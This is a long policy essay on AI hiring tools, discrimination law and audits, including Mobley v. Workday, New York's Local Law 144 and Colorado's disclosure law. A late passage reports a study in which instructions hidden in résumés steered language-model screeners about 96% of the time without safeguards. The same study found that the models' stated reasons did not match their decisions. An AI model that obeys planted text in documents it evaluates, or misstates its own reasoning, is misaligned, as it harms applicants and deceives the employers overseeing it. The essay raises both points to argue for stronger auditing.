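Suppose a Black applicant sued over one of the 82 pymetrics positions that showed adverse impact. The records would give her strong evidence for the first step of her case. The employer would then need evidence that play in the games predicts performance in that job. The third step, showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, is easier with software than with a recruiter. A vendor can build several models of similar accuracy and compare their gaps in selection rates, so she can point to a specific alternative, which she couldn't do if a recruiter had relied on intuition.

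Software also makes it easier for applicants to bring claims as a group. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) the Supreme Court rejected a class action for about 1.5 million women, largely because thousands of managers had used their own discretion and no common practice linked their decisions. One scoring model used for thousands of applicants is much closer to a common practice. This is a good argument for the firm-tool view, and a better one than Kelley's.

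Age claims are harder to win because the employer has to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have also held that the disparate-impact part of the age law protects employees but not outside applicants, though their rulings do not bind courts in California.

President Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and to review their pending cases. The order could not change Title VII, so applicants can still sue. But in September 2025 the EEOC moved to close its remaining disparate-impact charges. The agency can demand an employer's records at no cost to the person who filed the charge. Without the agency's help, that person has to find a lawyer willing to take the case and get the records through the court.

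The order weakens the claim that existing law is enough, because public agencies did much of the enforcement. Kelley takes the EEOC's silence on AI as a sign that the agency found no gap in the law, but the order has been a simpler explanation since 2025. Birbal's testimony of April 2026 relied on an EEOC document that applied the 1978 guidelines to algorithms. Less than two months later, the Justice Department called those guidelines unlawful.

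### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with a disability. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports his claim that companies using Workday's platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. One rejection arrived before two in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Suing the employers, which all used Workday, would have taken dozens of separate cases, each about a single vacancy.

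Discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and unions, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him rewrite it. The new version relied on the statutes' definition of an employer, which includes an employer's agents. The EEOC, then under the Biden administration, filed a brief in support.

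In July 2024 Lin let the case go ahead on that theory. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose. But she held that a company can be an employer's agent if it performs a traditional hiring function the employer has handed over, such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program does the work. She distinguished this from a spreadsheet, which only carries out the employer's instructions. Defenders of existing law can fairly cite the ruling, since it brought a vendor within reach of a 1964 statute without new legislation. But Lin reached that result by rejecting the idea that screening software is just the employer's tool.

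On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective action for age discrimination, which let the plaintiffs invite other applicants aged 40 and over to opt in. More than 15,000 have done so. Sellers cites court filings that put the number of applications rejected through Workday's tools at about 1.1 billion. That number is a poor measure of AI screening, because it may include rejections that recruiters decided on and sent through Workday.

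On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled on Workday's attempt to have several claims dismissed. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not protect applicants outside the state who sought jobs elsewhere. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, she had called this "odd" at a hearing earlier that month, because it seemed to leave the company subject to the laws of every state and country where applicants live. She ruled that California law could apply, since Workday had allegedly directed the conduct from its headquarters there. She also kept a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that its technology considers only job qualifications, which would answer a charge of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact.

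The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes, which would include every qualifying applicant who does not opt out. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The case concerns three features, one that compares a résumé with a posting, one that measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and one that finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says two companies built them and each customer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

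Workday says the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, it would suggest the features made little difference to these applicants. But most job applications end in rejection or silence, so similar accounts from the two groups of employers prove little without selection rates for each.

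In March, Lin will decide whether one case can cover all these people, not whether the software discriminates. Workday opposes a single case by appealing to the firm-tool view, arguing that if each employer makes its own decision, a court has to examine the jobs one by one. Few applicants could afford to litigate that way. Those who hold the firm-tool view rely on the courts to protect applicants, but the view is also the best argument for keeping applicants' claims separate.

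### What lawsuits miss

Most applicants can't sue because they don't know that software scored them. Mobley inferred it from the speed and hour of his rejections. Someone rejected by software during working hours, two weeks after applying, would have no reason to suspect it. Members of the age collective face the same problem, because they must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday and its customers hold most of the records. Laws that require employers to notify applicants would help, and some applicants have sued vendors under credit-reporting law to see their files.

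Records obtained in a lawsuit may lack the information needed to test the claim. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age, which is the basis of the collective's claim. If so, nobody can currently use that data to test a claim that more than 15,000 people have joined.

A disparate-impact claim also concerns only one employer's practice at a time. Suppose ten banks use one vendor, and each bank's model passes 58% of Black and 60% of White applicants. No bank has a gap worth suing over. If the models reject the same people at all ten banks, those people have no claim, because none of the banks did anything unlawful. The agent theory lets applicants sue the vendor, but it does not make repeated rejection unlawful. People outside any protected group, such as the small-college graduates in Creel and Hellman's example, have no claim either,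 however good their evidence that employers are rejecting the same people.

Lawsuits also work poorly against software that several companies built together. Sharma and Molamohammadi, who reviewed the research and the rules of the EU, Colorado and New York City, argue that each company in the chain can believe it is complying while the combined system discriminates. Their example is a résumé parser that is harmless by itself but contributes to bias once an employer adds a ranking algorithm and a cut-off. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80% of applicants in groups A and B have the three years' experience a job requires, but the parser fails to read the dates on 5% of group A's résumés and 25% of group B's, perhaps because group B more often uses a foreign format. The parser rejects nobody, so it has no selection rate to check. The employer's filter applies the same rule to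 everyone, but it treats missing dates as no experience, so 76% of group A pass and only 60% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.79.

Sharma and Molamohammadi go further and say that even if all the companies cooperated, none would see enough to audit the whole system. They did not test this claim on a real system, and it seems too strong. In the example, an employer that compared its own selection rates would find the gap, and would probably find the cause from ten misread résumés. The law is also more flexible than they suggest, because an applicant who can't separate the components may challenge the process as a whole. Their argument is more convincing about who has to fix the problem. The employer is liable but can't open the parser, and the parser's vendor doesn't know what the filter does with a missing date. A large employer can demand tests and compensation in its contract, but a small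 one usually has to accept the vendor's terms.

Employers and software vendors have each tried to limit their own share of the blame. In 2024 the HR Policy Association urged California to scrap a proposed rule on automated hiring because it could greatly increase employers' liability for technology supplied by others. Workday argues in court that the employers made the decisions. Both positions are reasonable for the party that holds them, but if courts and legislators accepted both, nobody would be accountable for a rejection that neither company intended.

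## Audits: who may inspect a hiring system, and what they must look at

An applicant who wants to challenge hiring software needs records that the vendor and the employer hold, and usually cannot tell in advance whether a challenge is worthwhile. An audit can reveal these records without a lawsuit, but companies use the word "audit" for anything from a review of a vendor's paperwork to an examination of its code. The best-known audit law, New York City's, lets employers decide whether it covers them, and few have published an audit.

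### Who orders it, who pays, what they see and who reads it

An audit's usefulness depends on who orders it, who pays the auditor, what the auditor can examine, and who sees the result. With the narrowest access, an auditor sees only the vendor's documents or totals such as selection rates. Fuller access may include the record of each application, the ability to run the model on test cases, or the code and training data. Deployment records show each employer's cut-off score and how its recruiters used the scores. The auditor may have to get these records from the employer, even if the vendor cooperates.

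*Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Alex Engler's essay for the Brookings Institution, compares two early audits. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA, which read the documentation for one assessment and discussed improvements with staff and outsiders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models. HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release and required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a nondisclosure agreement. pymetrics gave researchers from Northeastern University its source code, data and documentation. The researchers examined seven models, some chosen at random, and stress-tested the code with made-up data. pymetrics paid them through a grant before it knew the results, and they kept the right to publish, but they did not disclose bias statistics for the finished models.

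| | Who orders it | Who pays the auditor | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor-commissioned audit | The vendor | The vendor | What the vendor allows | Whoever the vendor chooses |
| Regulator's inspection | A public authority | The authority | What the law requires or the company accepts | The authority, and the public in part |
| Independent research | The researchers | Usually a university or a grant | What the vendor agrees to share | Anyone who reads the paper |

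The study of 4.2 million pymetrics applications was independent research, but it too depended on the vendor's goodwill. Bommasani and colleagues had access to the data only until 31 December 2025. An audit right is a legal power to inspect a system, its data or its results without the owner's consent, so it would remove that dependence.

### What New York City requires

Local Law 144 does not create such a right. It makes employers commission an audit and publish a summary. The city passed it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The department's guidance, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), and the rules set out these steps:

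1. The employer works out whether the law covers its tool. The tool must use machine learning or a similar technique, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. A tool meets the second test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The job must also belong to a New York City office.
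2. Every year an independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.
3. The employer posts a summary on its website, including the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.
4. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer notifies candidates who live in the city and tells them which qualifications or characteristics it will assess.
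5. An employer that breaks these rules faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Plain filters, such as a minimum number of years' experience, probably fall outside the law because they don't use machine learning. Software that searches a résumé bank and invites people to apply probably does too, because those people have not yet applied for a specific position.

Local Law 144 does not require any particular audit result. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can go on using it under that law, although discrimination law still applies. Applicants also have less choice than the notice may suggest, because employers have to provide an alternative process only where another law requires one, for example because of a disability. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by asking for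 an alternative process or an accommodation, but most applicants can avoid the tool only by not applying.

### How employers leave the law's scope

Suppose two employers use the same scoring tool. The first bases 40% of its decision on the score and 30% on each of two other criteria. The law applies because the score counts for more than either of the others. The second weights all three equally, so the law does not apply unless the employer uses the score to overrule the other criteria. An applicant sees no difference between the two employers, and the city would have to ask each one how it weighs the score.

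Kelley's argument against the law used a figure from *Null Compliance* (2024), a field study by Wright and colleagues that found 18 published audits among 391 employers. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to half an hour per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had posted both. The researchers drew most of the sample from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses.

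Wright and colleagues describe the other employers as in "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether they are complying with the law. An employer without a published audit may use no such software, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that its tool is out of scope, or may have paid for an audit and hidden the result. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The study is strong evidence against letting companies decide in private whether a rule covers them.

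Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. In interviews for a companion study, however, auditors said that many tools on the market, if not most, break that rule, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold an unfavourable audit, because a single violation fined at the top rate every day would cost $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit could cost far more.

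An audit can help applicants in court even if it doesn't improve the software. Anway, writing for the labour-law blog OnLabor, applies the law professor Andrew Selbst's argument that audits are useful partly because they create documents. A published audit may show that the employer knew about a gap, so its lawyers may advise against publishing. Lawmakers could protect employers that publish from being sued over the results, but applicants would then lose some of the evidence they need.

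### What the published audits leave out

New York's rules let an auditor pool data from many employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed some of its own data or is using the tool for the first time. A bank that supplied 200 applications to a pool of 200,000 could post ratios based on a group that includes only 0.1% of its own applicants. The pymetrics records showed that an acceptable average can hide large gaps in particular positions.

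For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had each posted audits of HireVue tools that probably included results from the same analyses. Other audits used test data, which the rules allow when real data are scarce. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another audit's test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such results do not show how a tool treats real applicants.

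Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the more favourable figures in *Null Compliance*, because each audit reports many ratios and is counted here if even one is below 0.8.

Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. If $n$ applicants are known to belong to a group, $s$ of them passed, and $x$ applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate $r$ lies somewhere in the range

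$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le r \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Suppose 50 of 100 Black applicants pass, and 60% of White applicants do. The impact ratio is 0.83. If another 50 applicants did not state their race, and all of them were Black, the ratio could be anything from 0.56 to 1.11, depending on how many of them passed. By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers say the assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants have the same racial and sex mix as the others, the share falls to 28%.

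### Enforcement by complaint

DCWP relies mainly on complaints, and its guidance asks people who complain to name the tool, which someone who got no notice is unlikely to be able to do. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. In 32 companies' published audits, the department had found one problem and the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems.

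Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and therefore benefits from stricter enforcement. DCI also carried out all the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found duplicated results. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will ask for demonstrations of tools and make complaints easier to file. But it refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, citing limited resources and saying there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It is unlikely to find such evidence if it waits for complaints from people who don't know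 which software rejected them.

The city has since ordered more research but has not changed the audit duty. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including in hiring, and does not cover private employers. In August, Cunningham and Witt (2026) still singled out the Comptroller's report in their legal update on Local Law 144.

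### Britain's inspections

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools. All of the companies had agreed to take part. The ICO (2024) made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part.

Auditors from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found faults that impact ratios would not reveal. According to Mondaq's *AI tools in recruitment*, some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics. Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools* also mentions a lack of accuracy testing. According to A&O Shearman's *UK ICO makes recommendations on AI in recruitment*, several vendors wrongly described themselves as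 processors of personal data. A processor handles data on another company's instructions, while a controller decides why and how to use the data and has more legal duties. The vendors' claim resembles Workday's argument that it is only a software supplier. The ICO rejected the vendors' claim after looking at what they did.

The ICO then gathered evidence from over 30 employers that volunteered, for its March 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*. Most thought their tools only supported decisions. According to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), the regulator found that in practice the software was making decisions without meaningful human involvement. The British legal test differs from New York's, but the finding shows that employers can honestly misjudge how much their software decides. A law that depends on their judgement will therefore miss some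 of the tools it was meant to cover.

Both British exercises relied on companies to volunteer, and those with something to hide had good reason not to. Zhao and Wei point out that published reports of regulators' audits may also leave out the companies' names and details of individual models. Applicants then learn that some tools filter people unlawfully but not which ones.

### Proposals for a stronger duty

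Ajunwa argues that US discrimination law already implies a duty to audit, because employers owe applicants a duty of care not to restrict equal opportunity, and those that use hiring algorithms can meet that duty only by auditing them regularly. In addition to internal audits, she proposes an external certificate, the Fair Automated Hiring Mark. She would also require employers to keep records. In one of her examples, a 53-year-old man gives up on applying for a job that requires a degree because the form's menu of graduation years goes back only to 2000. The system may keep no record of his attempt, so an auditor who looked only at completed applications would miss him.

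To improve the quality of audits, Engler proposes that auditors be able to examine some combination of data, code and trained models, and that they not assume the company is acting in good faith. They should be paid before they deliver the results and have no other financial ties to the company. Because a vendor may build hundreds or thousands of models a year, Engler would let the auditor take random samples from each type of model or job. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, shows why such standards are necessary. New York's rules specify the ratios to report but let the auditor decide what access to have, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

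The pymetrics study supports testing each position separately, at the cut-off the employer uses. New York prescribes the median score instead, which is a poor substitute because the impact ratio changes with the cut-off. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities at every point in the range of scores. They also want employers to register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and the regulator to keep all audits in one public place. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so the old figures disappeared.

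To close the gap in scope, Wright and colleagues would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. This is the most important change to New York's law, because better audits achieve little if employers can opt out of them. It would cover more harmless tools, but a vendor that had the records could show at modest cost that its tool was harmless. The duty should also apply to vendors. A city can regulate local employers but has little power over a software company based elsewhere, so a state or national law would work better.

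Researchers need a separate legal route to hiring-system data, since regulators have limited staff and may not ask the questions that matter most to applicants. Bommasani and colleagues call for new pathways for independent research, and Engler suggests opening the data of job platforms such as LinkedIn and Indeed. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model, because it lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms.

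### Cost, secrecy and privacy

If 100 employers each commission an audit of the same tool, they pay for much of the same work 100 times. A single audit of the vendor would be cheaper, if it reported results separately for each employer and position. Calculating impact ratios takes little effort once the records exist. Inspecting code and interviewing staff is expensive, but sampling can reduce the cost. A fixed cost is still a greater burden for a small vendor than for Workday, which is a good reason to scale the duty to the number of applicants a vendor screens.

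Trade secrecy is a weaker argument against letting auditors inspect a hiring system than against publishing how it works. The Northeastern researchers read pymetrics's source code under a nondisclosure agreement and still published their findings. Auditors can also run tests through a secure connection without receiving a copy of the model. Vendors have a better case for keeping exact scoring rules from the public, because applicants could tailor their answers to the rules.

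Applicants' privacy is harder to protect, because an auditor looking for racial gaps needs to know applicants' race. Guessing race from names would fill in missing answers, but the ICO criticised vendors for doing much the same, and New York bans inferred data from its audits. An auditor can reduce the uncertainty without guessing. In the earlier example, 50 applicants did not state their race. If the auditor also knows that 25 of them passed, the possible range for the Black impact ratio narrows from 0.56–1.11 to 0.67–1.00. This does not reduce applicants' privacy, since the vendor already knows who passed. Collecting voluntary answers separately from the application and giving the auditor only coded records would also help, although some people will always decline to answer.

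The most damaging objection to New York's model concerns auditors' pay. An auditor that fails its clients' tools will probably lose clients. The law bars auditors from having a financial interest in the company but not from depending on its fees. Wright and colleagues note that researchers have found third-party auditors fabricating data in pollution control. Engler thinks financial auditing works better because investors want honest accounts, auditors face liability for fraud, and the government can check the work. Hiring audits have none of these safeguards. Paying auditors in advance would reduce the pressure on them in a single audit, but they would still have reason to please a client whose contract they hoped to win again next year. A regulator could assign auditors itself, or repeat a random sample of audits and publish the names of firms whose results don't hold up.

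### A specimen audit of a vendor with 100 employers

Imagine that an inspector has a legal right to examine a vendor that scores applicants for 100 employers. If each employer hires for 11 positions, as in the pymetrics records, there are 1,100 positions to check. The inspector would ask for the following:

| Request | Faults it could reveal |
|---|---|
| List of clients, positions, model versions and cut-offs, with dates | Employers that use scoring but say they don't; one model used by several employers; untested updates |
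| Every application, with score, result, stated race and sex, and a code for each applicant | Gaps in particular positions; people rejected by one client after another |
| Abandoned applications and error logs | Forms that stop people before the software scores them |
| A sample of résumés with the fields the parser extracted | Misread dates and foreign qualifications |
| Permission to run the live system on test applications | Unstable scores; sensitivity to irrelevant details; hidden instructions that work |
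| Training data, validation studies and discarded models | Unrepresentative model employees; no link to job performance; a fairer model the vendor rejected |
| Recruiters' activity logs, from the employers | Human review that exists only on paper |

The inspector would start with the ratios, since a computer can calculate them for every position that has enough applicants. Bommasani and colleagues set the minimum at 30 people who had stated their race. The inspector could examine the positions with clear gaps first, then a random sample of the others. If one model in ten had a fault that the ratios did not show, a random sample of ten models would miss every faulty one about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and a sample of 30 would do so about 4% of the time.

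The next step is to test the live system. Privacy International had only free trials, but an inspector could use an employer's actual settings. *Can AI Judge You* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) shows why those settings matter. In its tests of four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, the order in which a model saw two candidates significantly affected its choice between them. Instructions hidden in a résumé succeeded about 96% of the time without safeguards and less than 6% with them. The models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions, so an inspector should not accept the software's written explanation as evidence of how it reached a result.

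Recruiters' logs would show whether anyone opens the applications that the software marks down. If recruiters at one employer opened only 2 of 900 such applications, the employer's claim that people make the decisions would be hard to believe. Asking all 100 employers for logs would be slow, so the inspector might begin with ten, including some that say they don't rely on the scores.

The coded records would let the inspector count people whom several different employers turned away, but would not show whether the software was wrong about them. Finding that out would require the experiment Bana suggested, in which employers let a random group of applicants through regardless of score. A right to inspect existing records would not cover this experiment, so either the law would have to authorise it separately or the inspector would have to find willing employers.

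## What applicants and the public are entitled to know

An audit describes how hiring software treats applicants as a group, but a rejected applicant usually wants to know whether software played a part in her own rejection and whether it got a fact about her wrong. From 1 January 2027 Colorado will require employers to tell her much of this, though a court order has put enforcement on hold. European data protection law already gives applicants similar rights. But no law requires anyone to tell her that five rejections from five employers had the same cause, and a public register would only partly fill that gap.

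### Who needs to know what

The word "transparency" covers four duties, which give different people different information:

| Duty | Who gets the information | What they can do with it | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Every applicant, before the decision | Ask for an accommodation, or apply elsewhere | How the software will judge them |
| Explanation and contest | A rejected applicant | Correct a wrong date, ask a person to reconsider | How other applicants fared |
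| Documentation | The employer, from the vendor | Configure and monitor the software | How it performs for other clients |
| Public register | Anyone | See which employers use which software | Why it rejected a particular person |

Ontario requires employers with 25 or more employees to state in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, policy analyst Farzad Shahinfard calls this a sensible first step. The notice alerts disabled applicants who may need a different kind of assessment.

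An explanation helps an applicant only if it gives her something to check. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill summarises a comment she filed on Colorado's draft rules. An applicant who hears that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the applicant hears that her record showed four months of relevant experience and the job required twelve, she can ask whether four is right, or whether the employer left out a job that should have counted.

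### Colorado's law

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 but never put it into effect. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on the companies that build and use "high-risk" AI, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). In May 2026 the state replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a narrower law that relies on disclosure:

1. The vendor gives the employer a description of the software's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, the categories of training data, and instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also report significant updates.
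2. The employer notifies applicants before it uses the software. A prominent link near the application form is enough.
3. If the software "materially influenced" a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language.
4. If the applicant asks, the employer names the software, its version and its developer, and lists the types and sources of personal data it used.
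5. The applicant can have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for a person with authority to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Colorado's law covers any technology that computes a score, ranking or recommendation from personal data. It can therefore cover a filter for years of experience, which New York City's audit law probably does not. It exempts advertising and search, so it does not help jobseekers with vacancies they never saw. Littler's *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* reads the law as excluding applicants who live outside the state. That is doubtful, because the definition of a "consumer" also includes anyone a company evaluates for access to an opportunity in Colorado, which seems to include a Texan who applies for a job in Denver.

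The vendor's documents do not have to include selection rates by race or sex, so an employer may learn what the software is for without learning which groups it tends to reject. The documents could still help where several companies built the software together. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of the rules, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require a vendor that builds on another company's language model to obtain that company's documents and pass them on to employers.

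The law also requires courts in discrimination cases under state law to divide responsibility between the vendor and the employer according to each one's share of the fault. A contract cannot make one company pay for the other's discrimination, which protects small employers that have to accept a vendor's terms. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the software in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to.

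The right to have a person reconsider a decision may be the hardest to use. The average pymetrics position had about 1,000 applications that the models did not recommend. If one in ten of those applicants asked for a review, and each review took 20 minutes, a recruiter would spend 33 hours on reviews for a single position. Many employers will want to call that commercially unreasonable.

### When a recruiter has seen the score

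The duties that follow a rejection depend on whether the software materially influenced the decision. Under the law, its output must have been more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. Employers often say that a person decided, but rules the attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 make them prove it. The recruiting consultant Staney (2026) quotes the main provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. If the software produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about an applicant, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it influenced the decision.

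In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and looks at their scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but evidence of the review would probably rebut it. The employer could not rebut it if the manager had hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else. To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence that the person deciding independently reviewed substantial other information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise. A decision that went against the software's output also counts in the employer's favour.

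An earlier draft applied the presumption whenever the employer had reviewed the output and the decision was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer and an accurate tool will often agree. That is true, but only the employer has evidence of how its reviewer reached the decision. An employer that cannot rebut the presumption has to write to the applicant and perhaps reconsider her application, but the presumption does not establish discrimination.

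A bigger weakness is that the employer first decides whether it can rebut the presumption. If it thinks it can, it sends no letter, and the applicant cannot tell it apart from an employer that ignores the law. New York's audit law has the same problem. EPIC, a privacy group, told the attorney general in October that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility.

The rules are stricter about the review that a rejected applicant requests. The employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI may not assist. A trained reviewer must look at the primary evidence and not default to the software's output. This precaution is sensible because Privacy International warned that a low score could make the next recruiter who opens the file harsher, though a reviewer who has already seen the score may still find it hard to ignore.

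### Whether Colorado can enforce it

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and applicants cannot sue under it. A company has 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. According to Crenshaw, the department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust.

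Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 Act in April 2026. The resulting court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's ruling. Staney noted on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final. From 1 January, employers will therefore have duties that the state may not yet be able to enforce. Applicants can still sue under Colorado's ordinary discrimination law.

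### California and other states

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but cover far fewer hiring decisions. They are part of the state's consumer privacy law, so they mostly apply to larger companies, such as those with revenue above roughly $28 million. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules also apply only when the software replaces human decision-making or comes close to it. An employer falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

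If a recruiter sees a low score, spends three minutes on the CV and rejects the applicant, California's rules probably do not apply, provided she understands the score and could have overruled it. Colorado's presumption does apply, and the employer would have to show that three minutes was enough. Technology companies prefer California's approach. Their trade association, CCIA (2026), asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools are outside the law where a person keeps full authority over the decision. But the British regulator found that employers can misjudge how much their software decides, which counts against a test that relies on the employer's own view.

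Where California's rules do apply, they give applicants more information in advance. The notice must explain how the software works and what the alternative process is, and applicants can later ask how the software used their data and what result it produced. Employers must also let people opt out or appeal to a person, unless the tool solely assesses someone's ability to do the job, works, and does not unlawfully discriminate. Vendors could describe most scoring software as solely assessing ability, and an employer would need something like an audit to know whether the tool meets all three conditions.

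California also has civil-rights rules, in force since October 2025, with a broader definition that includes software that only helps a person decide. The law firm Seyfarth says they clarify that existing discrimination law applies to such software. Illinois has required employers to tell applicants about AI in hiring since January 2026. Under the Connecticut duty that Mills describes, in force since October, employers must disclose in official layoff notices whether AI was involved.

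### The European route

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An employer may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the applicant has explicitly consented. If the employer relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can put her case, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

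In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case arose after a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company, was refused a loan. SCHUFA had argued that the lender made the decision. The court's reasoning also fits a hiring vendor whose clients reject nearly everyone with a low score. It fits less well if the vendor only processes data on the employer's instructions, in which case the employer has to answer for the decision.

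In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

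Some hiring products would struggle to provide such an explanation. When Privacy International added a requirement for one of the United Nations' official languages to a legal officer vacancy on Manatal, the candidates' score rose from 60% to 70%, although their CVs listed no language qualifications. The software gave no reason for the increase. Its written summaries are no substitute, because Roy and colleagues found a mismatch between the reasons models give and the decisions they make.

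The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but changed this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Employers no longer need one of the three justifications for most fully automated decisions, meaning those in which no person was meaningfully involved. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Employers must tell applicants about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. British courts may consider the two EU rulings but do not have to follow them.

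### Five rejections and one vendor

Suppose an accountant, Ana, applies to five employers that use the same vendor's software. It misreads a date on her CV and records four years at one firm as four months, so she gets a low score each time. A recruiter at each company glances at the score and rejects her.

| What Ana could get | Colorado | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's name | On request to each employer | On request to each employer | On request to each employer |
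| Her score | On request, under the October draft | On request | On request |
| The reason | The software's role in the decision | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Information about the decision |
| Reconsideration by a person | If commercially reasonable | Yes, if the decision counts as automated | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved |
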